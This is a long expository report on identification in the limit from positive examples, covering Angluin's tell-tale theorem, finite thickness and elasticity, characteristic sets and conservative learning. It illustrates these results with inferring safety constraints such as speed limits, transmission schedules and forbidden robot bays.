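| 18 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 18 | 18 | multiples of 18 |
| 12 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | none | stopgap |
| 30 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | none | stopgap |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 6 | multiples of 6 |
| 24 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 6 | multiples of 6 |

The guess "multiples of 18" is too strict, and the example 12 refutes it. The multiples of 1, 2 and 3 are too lax, and they fit every example the learner will see. The learner still never adopts them, because their tell-tales are {1}, {2} and {3}, and a device that obeys the rule never transmits at those ticks. Without the tell-tale requirement, the learner would have guessed the multiples of 1 from the first example onwards, which would permit transmission at every tick.

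The run also shows that the learner can be slow. If the device first transmits at tick 6 after a million other transmissions, the learner waits for all of them, which the proof allows because it requires only a finite wait. A learner designed for this class would guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far, and would have found 6 after two examples. Angluin's learner could have done so too with {12, 18} as the tell-tale for i = 6, but that choice would have made it slower on a presentation that started 6, 6, 6.

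Apart from its stopgap guesses, this learner never overgeneralises, even before it settles. It guesses Cⱼ only when all of Tⱼ has appeared, so the true set cannot be a proper subset of Cⱼ.

That does not make every guess safe to act on. Suppose exactly one of the machine's commands is forbidden. No candidate then lies inside another, so any single permitted command is a tell-tale, and the learner in effect guesses that the lowest-numbered command it has not yet seen is the forbidden one. If command 7 is forbidden and command 3 has not yet appeared, the learner may guess that only 3 is forbidden. This guess is not an overgeneralisation, because it wrongly forbids command 3, and the learner will correct it when 3 appears. Until then, a machine that acts on the guess may issue command 7.

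### The exact theorem, for ideal learners and for programs

The proof that tell-tales are enough assumes that the learner has access to them. An ideal learner is any function from finite sequences of examples to guesses, so it can have all the tell-tales built in, whether or not a program could compute them. For such learners, a class whose candidates are on a numbered list is identifiable in the limit from positive presentations if and only if every candidate has a tell-tale. Li, Jiang and colleagues state the theorem in this form in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), and Cipriani and colleagues prove it for learners without computational limits.

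A computable learner can succeed exactly when there is a single program that, given any number i, lists the members of a tell-tale of candidate i. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) attributes both directions of this result to Angluin, including the construction of such a program from any successful computable learner. Angluin also showed that the mere existence of tell-tales is not enough, because a class can have one for every candidate even though no program can learn it.

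Recent papers use the name "Angluin's condition" for both versions. Kalavasis and colleagues define it as the existence of tell-tales, while *On the Limits of Language Generation* includes the listing procedure in the definition. Checking a class of constraints for a real system requires the version with the procedure.

The program does not have to signal when a list is complete. It may print two members of a tell-tale and then run forever, with no indication of whether a third is coming. Lange and colleagues describe how Angluin's learner handles this. After n examples, it considers only the first n candidates, runs the listing program for n steps on each, and treats the members listed so far as the tell-tale. If Cⱼ is too lax, its tell-tale has a member outside the true set, and the program eventually lists that member. From then on the learner rejects Cⱼ, because that member never appears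 among the examples.

Before then, the learner may adopt Cⱼ. If the program takes a thousand steps to list the number 1 as the tell-tale of "multiples of 1", the list is empty until then and imposes no requirement, so the learner's first thousand or so guesses allow the device to transmit at every tick. The learner still succeeds in Gold's sense, but it is no longer guaranteed to avoid overgeneralising.

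We can construct a listing program from a computable learner by using the learner to search for a locking sequence. Given i, the program does the following.

1. It takes the first finite sequence of examples from Cᵢ, in some fixed order of all such sequences, and prints the examples in it.
2. It runs the learner on longer and longer continuations of that sequence, using only examples from Cᵢ, and looks for one that changes the guess.
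3. If it finds one, the sequence was not a locking sequence. The program moves on to the next sequence, prints its examples and searches again.

Some sequence on the list is a locking sequence, so the search eventually reaches a sequence after which no continuation from Cᵢ changes the learner's guess. That sequence must be a locking sequence, because a positive presentation of Cᵢ can begin with it and the learner has to end on the right guess. By then the program has printed only finitely many examples, all from Cᵢ, including every member of the locking sequence. Those members form a tell-tale, and the set is still a tell-tale with the extra examples added. The program then searches forever for a continuation that changes the guess, so it never determines that the printed set is complete.

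In a numbered list, the same set may appear under several numbers, and in Gold's model the learner has to settle on one of them. Charikar and colleagues let the learner keep switching among the correct set's numbers. This doesn't help an ideal learner, which can always answer with the set's lowest number, but it may help a program, because in general no program can decide whether two numbers stand for the same infinite set.

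The same limitation makes the theorem awkward to apply. To confirm that T is a tell-tale of P, an engineer must show that no candidate containing T lies properly inside P. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that this can be hard to verify with limited access to the candidates. The program that comes with an indexed family only decides whether a given example belongs to a given candidate, and no finite number of such tests can show that one infinite set lies inside another.

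## 1980 to 1991: conditions that are easier to check

If a class is infinite, an engineer cannot verify the tell-tales one candidate at a time. Angluin and her successors found three simpler conditions that each guarantee a computable learner: finite thickness, finite elasticity and the existence of characteristic sets. The conditions get weaker in that order, so each covers more classes than the last. None is necessary, so a class that fails all three may still be learnable.

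### Finite thickness

A class has *finite thickness* if each example belongs to only finitely many candidates. The radio rules have this property. If a device transmits at tick 12, its rule must be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, the divisors of 12. Angluin gave this condition in the 1980 paper on tell-tales. Shinohara (1986) notes in *Inductive Inference of Formal Systems from Positive Data* that the condition is convenient because it does not depend on how the candidates are numbered.

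Finite thickness guarantees that every candidate P has a tell-tale. For any example x in P, only finitely many candidates contain x. A tell-tale of P can therefore be formed from x and, for each of those candidates that is stricter than P, one example in P that the stricter candidate forbids.

The learner does not have to work out the tell-tales. Lange and colleagues describe a learner that keeps every candidate that fits the examples so far and guesses their intersection, which permits only what all of them permit. For the radio rules, that intersection is the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the ticks so far, so this is the faster learner that finds 6 from the ticks 18 and 12.

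For some classes no program can find all the candidates that contain a given example, so in general the learner considers only the first n candidates after n examples. It still succeeds because finite thickness ensures that the collection of remaining candidates eventually stops changing. By then the true set is one of them and the others all contain it, so their intersection is the true set.

The class of speed limits 0, 1, 2, … is learnable but lacks finite thickness, because a speed of 50 is permitted by infinitely many limits, namely every limit from 50 upwards. The class of all finite sets is also learnable without finite thickness.

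### Patterns in strings

According to Shinohara's *Inductive Inference of Monotonic Formal Systems from Positive Data* (1990), learning from permitted examples received little attention for more than ten years after Gold's theorem. Angluin revived the subject by finding nontrivial learnable classes. Shinohara considered the class of *pattern languages* one of the most interesting.

A pattern is a string of fixed symbols and variables. It permits every string made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same replacement wherever that variable occurs. For example, if a log records "open" as o, "close" as c and valves by number, the pattern oxcx, with the variable x, permits o3c3 and o12c12 but not o3c4, which records opening one valve and closing another.

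Pattern languages have finite thickness because replacing a variable never makes a string shorter. The string o3c3 has four symbols, so only patterns with at most four symbols can produce it. There are finitely many such patterns, ignoring variable names. The shortest strings that a pattern permits form a tell-tale.

If a variable may also disappear, the argument from length no longer works, because a long pattern can then produce a short string. Whether these *erasing* pattern languages are learnable remained an open question for many years. Lange and colleagues report that Daniel Reidenbach proved them unlearnable for alphabets of several sizes.

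### "One or more times" and "zero or more times"

Angluin found a similar divide among rules about repetition. A *restricted regular expression* is a sequence of symbols in which any part may be marked as repeatable. It cannot express "either this or that". A rule's meaning depends on whether repeatable parts occur one or more times, written +, or zero or more times, written \*. Let a stand for "check the area" and b for "move one step".

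With +, every symbol in the expression must appear at least once in every permitted sequence, so the class has finite thickness and is therefore learnable. For example, the sequence ab can only come from an expression with one a followed by one b. The a, the b and the pair as a whole may each be repeatable or not, which gives eight rules.

With \*, the class is not learnable if there are at least two symbols. The expression a\*b\* permits a run of checks followed by a run of moves, and either run may be missing. Writing it j times in a row permits every sequence with at most j such rounds. The expression (a\*b\*)\* allows any number of rounds, so it permits every sequence of checks and moves. It has no tell-tale, because any finite set of sequences fits within some number of rounds, and the stricter rule with that limit permits the whole set. This is the same problem as "some limit or none",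 with a limit on rounds instead of speed.

The same construction fails with +, because repeating the pattern a+b+ j times permits only sequences with exactly j rounds. The stricter rules then no longer form a chain in which each contains the one before.

### Finite elasticity

Suppose a machine has commands 0, 1, 2, … and exactly two of them are permitted. The class of possible rules lacks finite thickness, because command 7 belongs to {7, 8}, {7, 9} and infinitely many other candidates. The class is still easy to learn, since two different examples identify the rule. *Identification of Unions of Languages Drawn from an Identifiable Class* (Wright, 1989) introduced a weaker condition that covers such classes.

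Suppose a learner always guesses a candidate that contains every example so far, and an opponent always answers with an example that the guess does not contain. The opponent may choose any example, as long as some candidate still contains all the examples given. This produces examples w₀, w₁, w₂, … and candidates L₁, L₂, L₃, …, where each Lₙ contains w₀, …, wₙ₋₁ but not wₙ. A class has *finite elasticity* if no such sequence can continue forever.

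When each candidate permits exactly two commands, a run might start with the example 7, the guess {7, 8} and the example 9. The only possible guess is then {7, 9}. If the opponent next shows 4, no candidate contains all three examples and the run ends. For the speed limits, a run can continue forever, because the speeds 1, 2, 3, … exceed the limits 0, 1, 2, … in turn. The speed limits therefore lack finite elasticity, even though they are learnable.

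Finite thickness implies finite elasticity. In an endless run, every candidate contains the first example, w₀. No candidate appears twice, because Lₙ lacks wₙ and all later candidates contain it. So infinitely many different candidates contain w₀, which finite thickness rules out.

A class with finite elasticity also remains learnable if we add "everything is permitted" as a precaution, although the same addition made the speed limits unlearnable. No example can refute the added candidate, so it cannot be part of a run of refutations, and the elasticity stays finite. In the case of two permitted commands, seeing a third command shows that everything is permitted.

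Wright's original definition contained an error. It counted a run as endless only if each Lₙ lacked all the later examples wₙ, wₙ₊₁, wₙ₊₂, …, instead of just the next one, wₙ. This made endless runs rarer, so some unlearnable classes passed the test. One is the class in which at most one command is forbidden. It passes because none of its candidates lacks more than one command, although "nothing is forbidden" has no tell-tale. It fails the corrected test because the commands 1, 2, 3, … rule out "only 1 is forbidden", "only 2 is forbidden" and so on in turn.

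Motoki, Shinohara and Wright (1991) explain in *The Correct Definition of Finite Elasticity* that Motoki discovered the error and constructed a counterexample. Shinohara heard of it while writing a paper that relied on the faulty result, and he found a new definition that saved his proof.

### Characteristic sets

A *characteristic set* of a candidate P is a finite, non-empty set S of examples from P such that every candidate containing S also contains all of P. Once the learner has seen all of S, P is the smallest candidate that fits. Angluin introduced characteristic sets in her work on reversible automata, a restricted kind of machine for recognising sequences.

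Every characteristic set is a tell-tale, because a candidate that contains all of P cannot lie properly inside P. The converse fails when candidates overlap without either containing the other. In a class with the speed limits and the rule "between 20 and 70", {50} is a tell-tale of "at most 50" but not a characteristic set, because "between 20 and 70" permits 50 and forbids 10.

If a class has finite elasticity, we can build a characteristic set for any candidate P. We start with one example from P. Whenever some candidate contains all the examples chosen so far but not all of P, we add a member of P that the candidate lacks. The chosen examples and candidates form a run of refutations, so the process must stop. When it does, every candidate that contains the chosen examples contains all of P.

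Lange and colleagues credit Kobayashi with the theorem that characteristic sets are enough for a computable learner. The learner does not need access to the sets. After n examples, it can proceed as follows.

1. Keep those of the first n candidates that contain every example so far.
2. Call a remaining candidate eligible if it lacks at least one member of each remaining candidate before it on the list. Look for these members only among the first n elements of the domain.
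3. Guess the last eligible candidate.

Let P be the true set and Cₖ its first appearance on the list. Once every member of a characteristic set of P has appeared, every remaining candidate contains all of P. The remaining candidates before Cₖ are too lax because each has a member that P lacks. The learner eventually finds these members, and Cₖ becomes eligible. No remaining candidate after Cₖ is eligible, because to be eligible it would have to lack a member of P. The guess therefore settles on Cₖ.

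The existence of characteristic sets guarantees that a learning program exists, whereas Angluin showed that the existence of tell-tales does not. An engineer who has established finite thickness or finite elasticity therefore needs no separate program to list tell-tales.

The classes discussed so far show that none of the implications reverses.

| Class | Finite thickness | Finite elasticity | Characteristic sets | Tell-tales |
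|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiples of i | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| exactly two commands permitted | no | yes | yes | yes |
| speed limits 0, 1, 2, … | no | no | yes | yes |
| exactly one command forbidden | no | no | no | yes |
| some speed limit or none | no | no | no | no |

When exactly one command is forbidden, characteristic sets do not exist, because any finite set of permitted commands also fits a rule that forbids some other command.

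### Permitted regions made of several pieces

A permitted region may consist of several simple pieces. For example, a radio device might be permitted to transmit at multiples of 6 and at multiples of 10. The learner sees transmissions from both schedules, with nothing to show which schedule each belongs to.

Wright proved that if a class has finite elasticity, then so does the class of all unions of at most k of its members, for any fixed k. This class of unions is therefore learnable too. His proof used Ramsey's theorem, according to Kanazawa's *A Note on Language Classes with Finite Elasticity*. In the form needed here, the theorem states that if every pair of whole numbers has one of finitely many colours, some infinite set of numbers has pairs that are all the same colour.

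Suppose the unions of two pieces allow an endless run of refutations, with examples w₀, w₁, w₂, … and unions Aₙ ∪ Bₙ. Each union Aₙ ∪ Bₙ contains every earlier example wₘ, where m < n, but lacks wₙ. Colour the pair (m, n) red if wₘ is in Aₙ, and blue if it is only in Bₙ. Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite set of positions whose pairs all have one colour. If that colour is red, keep only those positions. Each remaining Aₙ then contains every earlier remaining example but lacks wₙ, so the sets Aₙ form an endless run of refutations in the original class, which contradicts its finite elasticity. If the colour is blue, the sets Bₙ give the same contradiction. For k pieces, the argument uses k colours.

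Learnability alone is not enough for this theorem. Suppose a robot works in two endless corridors, A and B, and the candidates for a single piece are

- corridor A as far as metre n, for each n,
- all of corridor B, and
- all of corridor A together with the first metre of corridor B.

This class is learnable. The first metre of B is a tell-tale of the last candidate, because none of the rules that limit the robot to part of A permits it. If unions of two pieces are also allowed, the robot may be permitted to use all of B, and the learner can then infer nothing about A from the first metre of B. The learner still has to decide whether A has a limit, and no finite set of positions can show that it has none.

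The number of pieces also needs a bound. Lange and colleagues give an example that can be translated into rules about commands. The candidates are "everything is permitted" and, for each j, "only command j is permitted". Each command belongs to exactly two candidates, so the class has finite thickness. But the class of all finite unions of candidates contains every finite set of commands and the set of all commands, so it is unlearnable by Gold's theorem. With a bound of k pieces, a learner that has seen k + 1 different commands can conclude that everything is permitted. A larger k keeps the class learnable, but the learner must see more commands before it can draw this conclusion.

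Wright's theorem concerns learning a union of languages as a whole. *Learning Languages in a Union* distinguishes this from identifying each language in the union. For a safety constraint, learning the whole union is enough, because the union determines what is permitted.

Moriyama and Sato proved that intersection and concatenation also preserve finite elasticity. Intersection requires a sequence to obey several constraints at once, and concatenation joins a sequence that obeys one constraint to a sequence that obeys another.

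Kanazawa proved a more general theorem that also covers imprecise records. Suppose each log entry could stand for only finitely many actions, and a rule about actions permits an entry if it permits at least one of those actions. If the class of rules about actions has finite elasticity, so does the resulting class of rules about entries.

Kanazawa also gives an example of a learnable class whose records are not learnable. The candidates are "all even numbers" and, for each n, "the odd numbers up to 2n + 1". A single example shows whether the rule is about even or odd numbers, so the class is learnable. If the log halves each number and drops the remainder, 6 and 7 both appear as 3. The first rule then permits every entry and the others permit entries up to n, so the recorded class is "some limit or none", which is not learnable.

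### Rule sets of bounded size

Unlike the pieces of a union, the rules of a grammar can affect each other, because one rule can apply to the result of another. Shinohara extended the idea of a bound to such rules. He proved that, for any fixed n, the class of sets that context-sensitive grammars with at most n rules can generate is learnable from permitted examples. Without the bound, the class includes every finite set as well as infinite ones, so by Gold's theorem it is not learnable from permitted examples.

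Grammars with at most n rules can still generate infinitely many different sets, because a rule can be of any length. Learnability is therefore less obvious than it is for machines with at most n states, which can recognise only finitely many sets over a given alphabet.

Shinohara's proof relies on the rules in these grammars never making a string shorter, so a grammar cannot produce a string using a rule whose result is longer than that string. For any finite set of strings, therefore, only finitely many grammars with at most n rules need all their rules to produce the set, apart from differences in the names of auxiliary symbols.

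He used this to show that the class has finite elasticity. Suppose an infinite sequence of refutations uses grammars with at most n rules. There are two cases.

- Some finite set of the examples is enough to make every grammar from some point onwards need all its rules. Then only finitely many permitted sets can occur after that point, but a run never repeats a candidate.
- No finite set of the examples is enough. Then, for longer and longer initial stretches of the examples, we can remove a rule from some grammar in the run so that it still produces the whole stretch but not the next example. These smaller grammars give another endless run, with at most n − 1 rules each.

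Repeating the argument eventually leaves grammars with no rules. They all define the same set, and one candidate cannot sustain an endless run.

The same method applies to logic programs, whose rules have the form "A holds if B and C hold", provided no condition in a rule is ever longer than the conclusion. Shinohara had already proved a similar result for a related system of rules in *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful* (1990). An engineer has to choose the maximum number of rules, n, in advance, but can set it high because the class is learnable for every n. If the true constraint needs more than n rules, the class does not contain it and the guarantee no longer applies.

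## 1980 to 1999: computing tell-tales and the cost of avoiding overgeneralisation

For computable learners, Angluin's theorem requires a program that lists the members of each tell-tale, though the program need not indicate when a list is complete. Later work established what a learner can do without such a program, and what it gains if the program also stops when each list is complete. Lange and colleagues present these results together. In each row of the table, the condition on the left is necessary and sufficient for the result on the right.

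| Access to the tell-tales | What a computable learner can achieve |
|---|---|
| They exist, but perhaps no program can list them | Its guesses eventually all describe the right set, but it may change descriptions forever |
| A program lists each one without signalling the end | It settles on one correct guess, but may overgeneralise first |
| A program lists each one and then stops | It settles on one correct guess and never overgeneralises |

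### Tell-tales that no program can list

Angluin proved in 1980 that some indexed families have a tell-tale for every candidate, yet no computable learner can learn them. We can build such a family by including, for each program, candidates that the program fails to learn. We number all programs and give program e its own road, road e. Every example gives both the road and the speed. One candidate for road e is "no limit". We also want a limit that program e cannot distinguish from "no limit", and the Blums' argument about locking sequences shows how to look for one.

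1. Start with a sequence that contains only the speed 0, and make 0 the provisional limit.
2. Search for further speeds that would make program e change its guess.
3. If the search succeeds, add those speeds to the sequence, followed by the lowest speed that has not yet appeared. Make the highest speed so far the new provisional limit, and search again.

Program e fails on road e whether or not every search succeeds. If some search never succeeds, program e keeps the same guess whatever speeds follow. That guess cannot be right for both "no limit" and the current provisional limit, which permits every speed shown so far. If every search succeeds, the sequence becomes a positive presentation of "no limit" on which program e never stops changing its guess.

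The class has to include every provisional limit, because we can't tell which one will be the last. If every search succeeds, road e has infinitely many limits, and "no limit" would have no tell-tale. To avoid this, whenever we drop a provisional limit at step t of the construction, we let that candidate also permit stopping in lay-by t. "No limit" does not permit stopping in lay-bys, so the dropped limits don't lie inside it. At most one stricter candidate does, so "no limit" has a tell-tale. All the other candidates are finite and are their own tell-tales. The class is still an indexed family, because deciding whether a candidate permits stopping in lay-by t takes only t steps of the construction.

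A listing program cannot simply print the speed just above each provisional limit. One of those speeds would rule out the last limit, but on a road where every search succeeds, the program would print infinitely many speeds, and a tell-tale has to be finite.

### Correct guesses that never settle

*Behaviourally correct* learning requires only that, from some point on, every guess describes the true set. The learner may keep switching between correct descriptions, such as "at most 50" and "below 51", forever. In *Synthesizing enumeration techniques for language learning*, Baliga, Case and Jain (1996) proved that an indexed family is learnable in this sense exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale, whether or not a program can list it. They called the result surprising in both the 1996 paper and the journal version, *The Synthesis of Language Learners* (1999).

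A learner can use tell-tales without finding them if its guess is a program that prints permitted examples. After n examples, the learner keeps those of the first n candidates that contain every example so far. The guessed program runs in rounds numbered n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on. In round s, it looks only at the first s elements of the domain. It starts with the first kept candidate, goes down the list, and switches whenever a later candidate is a proper subset of its current one on those s elements. It then prints those of the s elements that belong to the candidate it ends on.

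Let P be the true set. After enough examples, every kept candidate listed before P properly contains it, and the first n elements already show the difference. In every round, the program therefore either starts with P or switches to P on reaching it. After that, it switches only to candidates that look smaller than P, so it never prints a violation. Once a tell-tale of P has appeared among the examples, no kept candidate lies properly inside P. Some may still seem to, but later rounds show that they do not. From then on, the program ends each round on P and prints all of P's members so far. Every guess from this point on describes P exactly, although the learner produces a new program after each example.

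A safety filter needs a yes or no for every action, which these guesses can't always provide. Such a program prints the permitted actions, so if an action hasn't appeared yet, nobody can tell whether it is forbidden or will be printed later. If all guesses must come from a list with a program that decides membership, being allowed to keep switching guesses doesn't help, and Lange and colleagues show how to convert a learner that keeps switching into one that settles. The new learner keeps its current guess as long as that guess contains all the examples and agrees with the original learner's latest guess on the first n elements of the domain. It eventually drops any wrong guess, and once the original learner's guesses have all become correct, it never drops a correct guess it adopts.

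### Changing a guess only when an example contradicts it

Angluin also defined a *conservative* learner, which changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. A conservative learner that identifies a class never overgeneralises on any presentation of a candidate in that class. No permitted example would contradict an overly lax guess, so the learner would keep it forever and fail.

A conservative learner never abandons a correct guess. In *A Guided Tour Across the Boundaries of Learning Recursive Languages*, Zeugmann and Lange connect this property with the philosopher Karl Popper's view of induction. They consider induction legitimate as long as evidence can refute every wrong conclusion.

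A conservative learner changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. With labelled examples, requiring this does not reduce what can be learned, because Gold's learner, which guesses the first candidate that fits all the labels, is already conservative. Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur (1992) note in *Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning* that the requirement does reduce what a program can learn from permitted examples alone.

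If a program can list all the elements of any candidate's tell-tale and then stop, a conservative learner is easy to build. The learner adopts a candidate only after that candidate's whole tell-tale has appeared among the examples, and keeps it until an example contradicts it.

### A class that forces lax guesses

In the early 1990s Lange and Zeugmann found a class that a program can learn, but not conservatively. Their proof uses the *halting problem*. When program k runs with its own number k as the input, it may stop or run forever, and no program can determine which for every k.

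In terms of speed limits, the class has a road for each program k. "No limit" is always a candidate for that road, and it is the only candidate if program k never stops. If program k stops after h steps, the limits 1, 2, …, h are also candidates.

There is no general way to tell which limits belong to the class, but the class is still an indexed family. Lange and Zeugmann showed this by counting the limits down from h. Candidate j for road k is the limit h − j if program k stops after h steps and h is greater than j, and "no limit" otherwise. To decide whether candidate 10 permits a speed of 45, we run program k for 55 steps. If it stops after 50 steps, the candidate is a limit of 40 and forbids 45. If it is still running after 55 steps, any limit it later produces will be above 45, so the candidate permits 45 whether or not the program stops.

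A computable learner can learn this class by running program k for n steps after n examples. While program k is still running, the learner guesses "no limit". Once program k has stopped, the learner has the value of h. It then guesses "no limit" if it has seen a speed above h, and otherwise guesses the highest speed so far (or 1, if it has seen only 0). If program k never stops, the learner always guesses "no limit", which is correct.

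This learner is not conservative. If program k stops after a million steps and the true limit is 50, the learner guesses "no limit" for almost a million examples. It then switches to guessing a limit, even if it has already seen the latest example a thousand times, because it times the switch by counting examples.

No program can avoid such guesses. Suppose a learner identified the class without ever overgeneralising. We could then find out whether program k stops:

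1. Show the learner the speeds 0, 1, 2, … on road k. Stop at the first speed m, from 1 upwards, at which its guess permits all speeds up to m and also m + 1. Such a speed must come, because the learner has to identify "no limit" from this sequence.
2. Run program k for m steps. If it has not stopped by then, it never will.

The second step is correct because a program that stopped later would put "limit m" in the class. Every speed shown so far is within that limit, but the learner's guess permits those speeds and also m + 1, so the learner would have overgeneralised on a road with a limit of m. If, say, the guess first permits an unseen speed after the learner has been shown the speeds 0 to 200, then program k stops within 200 steps or not at all.

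Since no program can solve the halting problem, every program that learns this class must, on some presentation, guess a rule that is too lax. This must happen for infinitely many roads, because a table could store the answers for any finite number of exceptions. Zeugmann and Lange conclude that overgeneralisation is "inevitable, in general" when a learner has only positive examples.

An engineer cannot avoid this problem by waiting for the learner to drop a lax guess, because no program can compute how long to wait. If one could, we would repeat the speed m for that long. If the learner still held the lax guess, "limit m" could not be in the class, and we would again know whether program k stops. If the learner had dropped it, we would show m + 1 and repeat the test with that speed. The learner eventually settles on "no limit", so this procedure would always end.

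The system could ignore the learner's guess and keep to speeds it has already observed. This is safe, but the system would then gain nothing when the learner correctly guesses that a road has no limit.

### Guesses from outside the class

Sometimes a learner can avoid lax guesses only if it is allowed to guess rules that are certainly false. Lange and colleagues describe a variant of the halting class in which each limited rule also permits every speed above h. For example, if program k stops after 50 steps, one candidate for road k is "at most 40, or above 50". A conservative learner that could guess only rules from this class would solve the halting problem, much as before.

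If the learner may make other guesses, it can start with "every speed x for which program k is still running after x steps". This rule correctly permits every speed if program k never stops, but permits only speeds below 50 if the program stops after 50 steps. In the second case, every candidate for the road permits speeds above 50, so an example eventually contradicts the guess. The learner then knows that program k stops and can run it to find h. Only finitely many candidates remain, each inside the next, and the learner can guess the strictest one that fits the examples.

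Extra guesses make no difference to identification in the limit when the learner does not have to be cautious. The last row of the opening table therefore needs the qualification that the program that lists each tell-tale and stops may have to work on a longer list of rules than the class itself.

### Classes that avoid these problems

Lange and Zeugmann built their class for the proof, and real speed limits are unlikely to depend on whether a program halts. More natural classes often have tell-tales that a program can compute in full. If the possible limits are 0, 1, 2, …, the program for limit n prints n and stops. For a pattern language, the program prints the shortest strings that the pattern permits. Zeugmann and Lange describe a conservative learner that waits for those strings.

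Finite thickness alone does not guarantee a conservative learner. The halting class has finite thickness, because each speed on road k belongs to at most h + 1 candidates, but it has no conservative learner. No program can take any example from that class, list all the candidates containing it and then stop. Lange and colleagues use the term *recursive finite thickness* for classes that have finite thickness and also have such a program. The radio rules qualify, because a program can list the divisors of any tick.

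With such a program, the learner that guesses the intersection of the remaining candidates can start from every candidate that contains the first example. The true set is always among the remaining candidates, so the guess never permits anything forbidden. The guess changes only when an example lies outside it, so the learner is conservative. Lange and colleagues report that conservative learning remains possible for unions of at most k candidates, as when a device follows two schedules at once.

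For many classes, too, a program can list the tell-tales if every candidate has one. Sato's *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages* (1995) studies classes with *M-finite thickness*. In such a class, any finite set of examples has only finitely many strictest candidates that fit it, and every candidate that fits contains one of them. The speed limits qualify, with or without "no limit", because the strictest limit that fits is always the highest speed seen so far. Sato reports that these classes have a computable learner whenever every candidate has a tell-tale. The learner may still make lax guesses along the way, since the halting class also has M-finite thickness.

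Zeugmann and Lange show that if a program can learn a class from labelled examples, with each new guess containing the previous one, then a conservative learner can learn it from permitted examples alone, without overgeneralising. For every candidate P in such a class, a program can produce a finite set A of permitted examples and a finite set B of violations such that any candidate containing A and avoiding B contains all of P. The set A is then a tell-tale of P, because a candidate that contained A and lay properly inside P would avoid B, as P does, and so would have to contain all of P, which is impossible. The learner can therefore ignore B and wait only for the examples in A.

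## Constraints on single states: which classes have tell-tales

Many safety rules apply to one state at a time. For example, a robot may have to stay out of a certain storage bay, whatever it did before. The permitted set of such a rule is a set of states, and by Angluin's theorem a class of these rules is learnable only if every candidate has a tell-tale. For many common classes, checking this takes only a few lines. Except where a source is credited, the proofs below were worked out for this report directly from the theorem.

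All states and thresholds are whole numbers or fractions, so a numbered list can hold all the candidates, and a program can check whether a candidate permits a state. For every class below that has tell-tales, a program can also print each tell-tale in full and stop. A computable learner can therefore learn the class without ever overgeneralising.

### Lists of forbidden states

Suppose a warehouse robot moves between storage bays numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the learner knows that exactly k of them are forbidden. Every rule in this class has a tell-tale. A stricter rule would have to forbid the same k bays and at least one more, but every rule in the class forbids exactly k. No rule's permitted set therefore lies properly inside another's, so any single permitted bay is a tell-tale. Lange and colleagues describe the case k = 1 as well known to be learnable.

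A learner for this class can guess that the k lowest-numbered bays the robot has not yet visited are forbidden. Suppose bays 3 and 8 are forbidden, and the robot visits 2, 0, 5, 1, 4, 7 and 6 in that order. The learner first guesses that 0 and 1 are forbidden, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 3 and 6. After the visit to bay 6, it correctly guesses 3 and 8 and never changes its guess again.

Every guess before the last one permits bay 8, so a second robot acting on one of those guesses could enter that bay, just as the machine could issue its one forbidden command. No finite record proves that an unvisited bay is permitted, because any two unvisited bays could be the forbidden pair.

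If the learner knows only that *at most* k bays are forbidden, the class fails the tell-tale condition for every k ≥ 1, because "nothing is forbidden" has no tell-tale. The same was true of the machine with at most one forbidden command. The class that allows any finite number of forbidden bays includes all these candidates and more, so it fails too.

Removing "nothing is forbidden" does not make the class learnable. If the class contains every rule that forbids one or two bays, "only bay 3 is forbidden" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of permitted bays also fits a rule that forbids bay 3 and some unvisited bay. Charikar and colleagues describe how a learner fails on this class if it lists all the single bays and pairs of bays in a fixed order and guesses the first entry that fits. "Only 3" has a finite place in the order, so some pair that includes bay 3, say 3 and 500, comes after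 it. If that pair is forbidden, the learner settles on "only 3" or "only 500" and permits a forbidden bay forever. The learner has to know the exact number of forbidden bays, because a class that allows two different numbers always contains rules without tell-tales.

Charikar and colleagues also consider learners that name several candidates at once and succeed if, from some point on, one of them is always right. They prove that m guesses are enough exactly when the class is a union of m learnable classes. "At most k forbidden" is a union of k + 1 learnable classes, one for each exact number of forbidden bays from 0 to k, so k + 1 guesses are enough. They also show that two guesses are not enough when up to two bays may be forbidden.

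A robot can eventually behave safely in the class "at most k forbidden", even though no learner can identify the rule, by avoiding the k lowest-numbered bays missing from the record. Once the record contains every permitted bay numbered below the highest forbidden one, those k bays include all the forbidden ones. If fewer than k bays are forbidden, the robot will also avoid a few harmless bays, and the set of harmless bays it avoids will keep changing as the record grows.

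The class has tell-tales if the engineer can list a finite number of suspect bays in advance and knows that all the others are safe. Ten suspects give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, and every finite class has tell-tales. The permitted suspects form a tell-tale, since any candidate that permits all of them permits everything the true rule does. (If no suspect is permitted, any permitted bay can serve as the tell-tale.) The learner forbids each suspect until the robot enters it. Its guess never permits a forbidden bay, so a second robot can safely act on it from the start.

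### Upper and lower limits

Some safety rules set a lower limit, such as the minimum distance a robot must keep from people. If distances are whole numbers of metres, "at least n" permits n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on. Its tell-tale is {n}, because every stricter rule forbids a distance of n. "No limit" is the same rule as "at least 0", so it is already in the class and has the tell-tale {0}. One permitted example of contact with a person therefore shows that there is no minimum distance.

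The learner guesses the smallest distance so far. If the first observation is 30 metres, it changes its guess at most 30 times.

Upper limits on speed have tell-tales only if "no limit" is not a candidate, as the proof of Gold's theorem showed. Lower limits on distance avoid this problem because distances have a smallest value, while speeds in the model have no largest value. If the domain has no smallest value, lower limits fail in the same way. Suppose a rule sets a minimum temperature, and temperatures can be any integer. Any finite set of temperatures has a lowest member, and a minimum at that temperature permits the whole set while being stricter than "no limit".

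Jain, Kinber and Wiehagen's *Language Learning from Texts* lists upper limits, lower limits and constraints that forbid exactly one number among what are probably the most important natural learnable classes.

With whole numbers, "less than 50" and "at most 49" are the same rule. With fractions, the choice between "less than" and "at most" determines whether the candidates have tell-tales. If the candidates are "at most c" for every fraction c from 0 upwards, then {c} is a tell-tale of "at most c", as it is for whole numbers. If they are "less than c" for every fraction c above 0, no candidate has a tell-tale, because another limit always fits between c and the highest speed in any finite set of permitted speeds. For example, if the highest speed in the set is 49.9, "less than 49.95" permits the whole set and is stricter than "less than 50".

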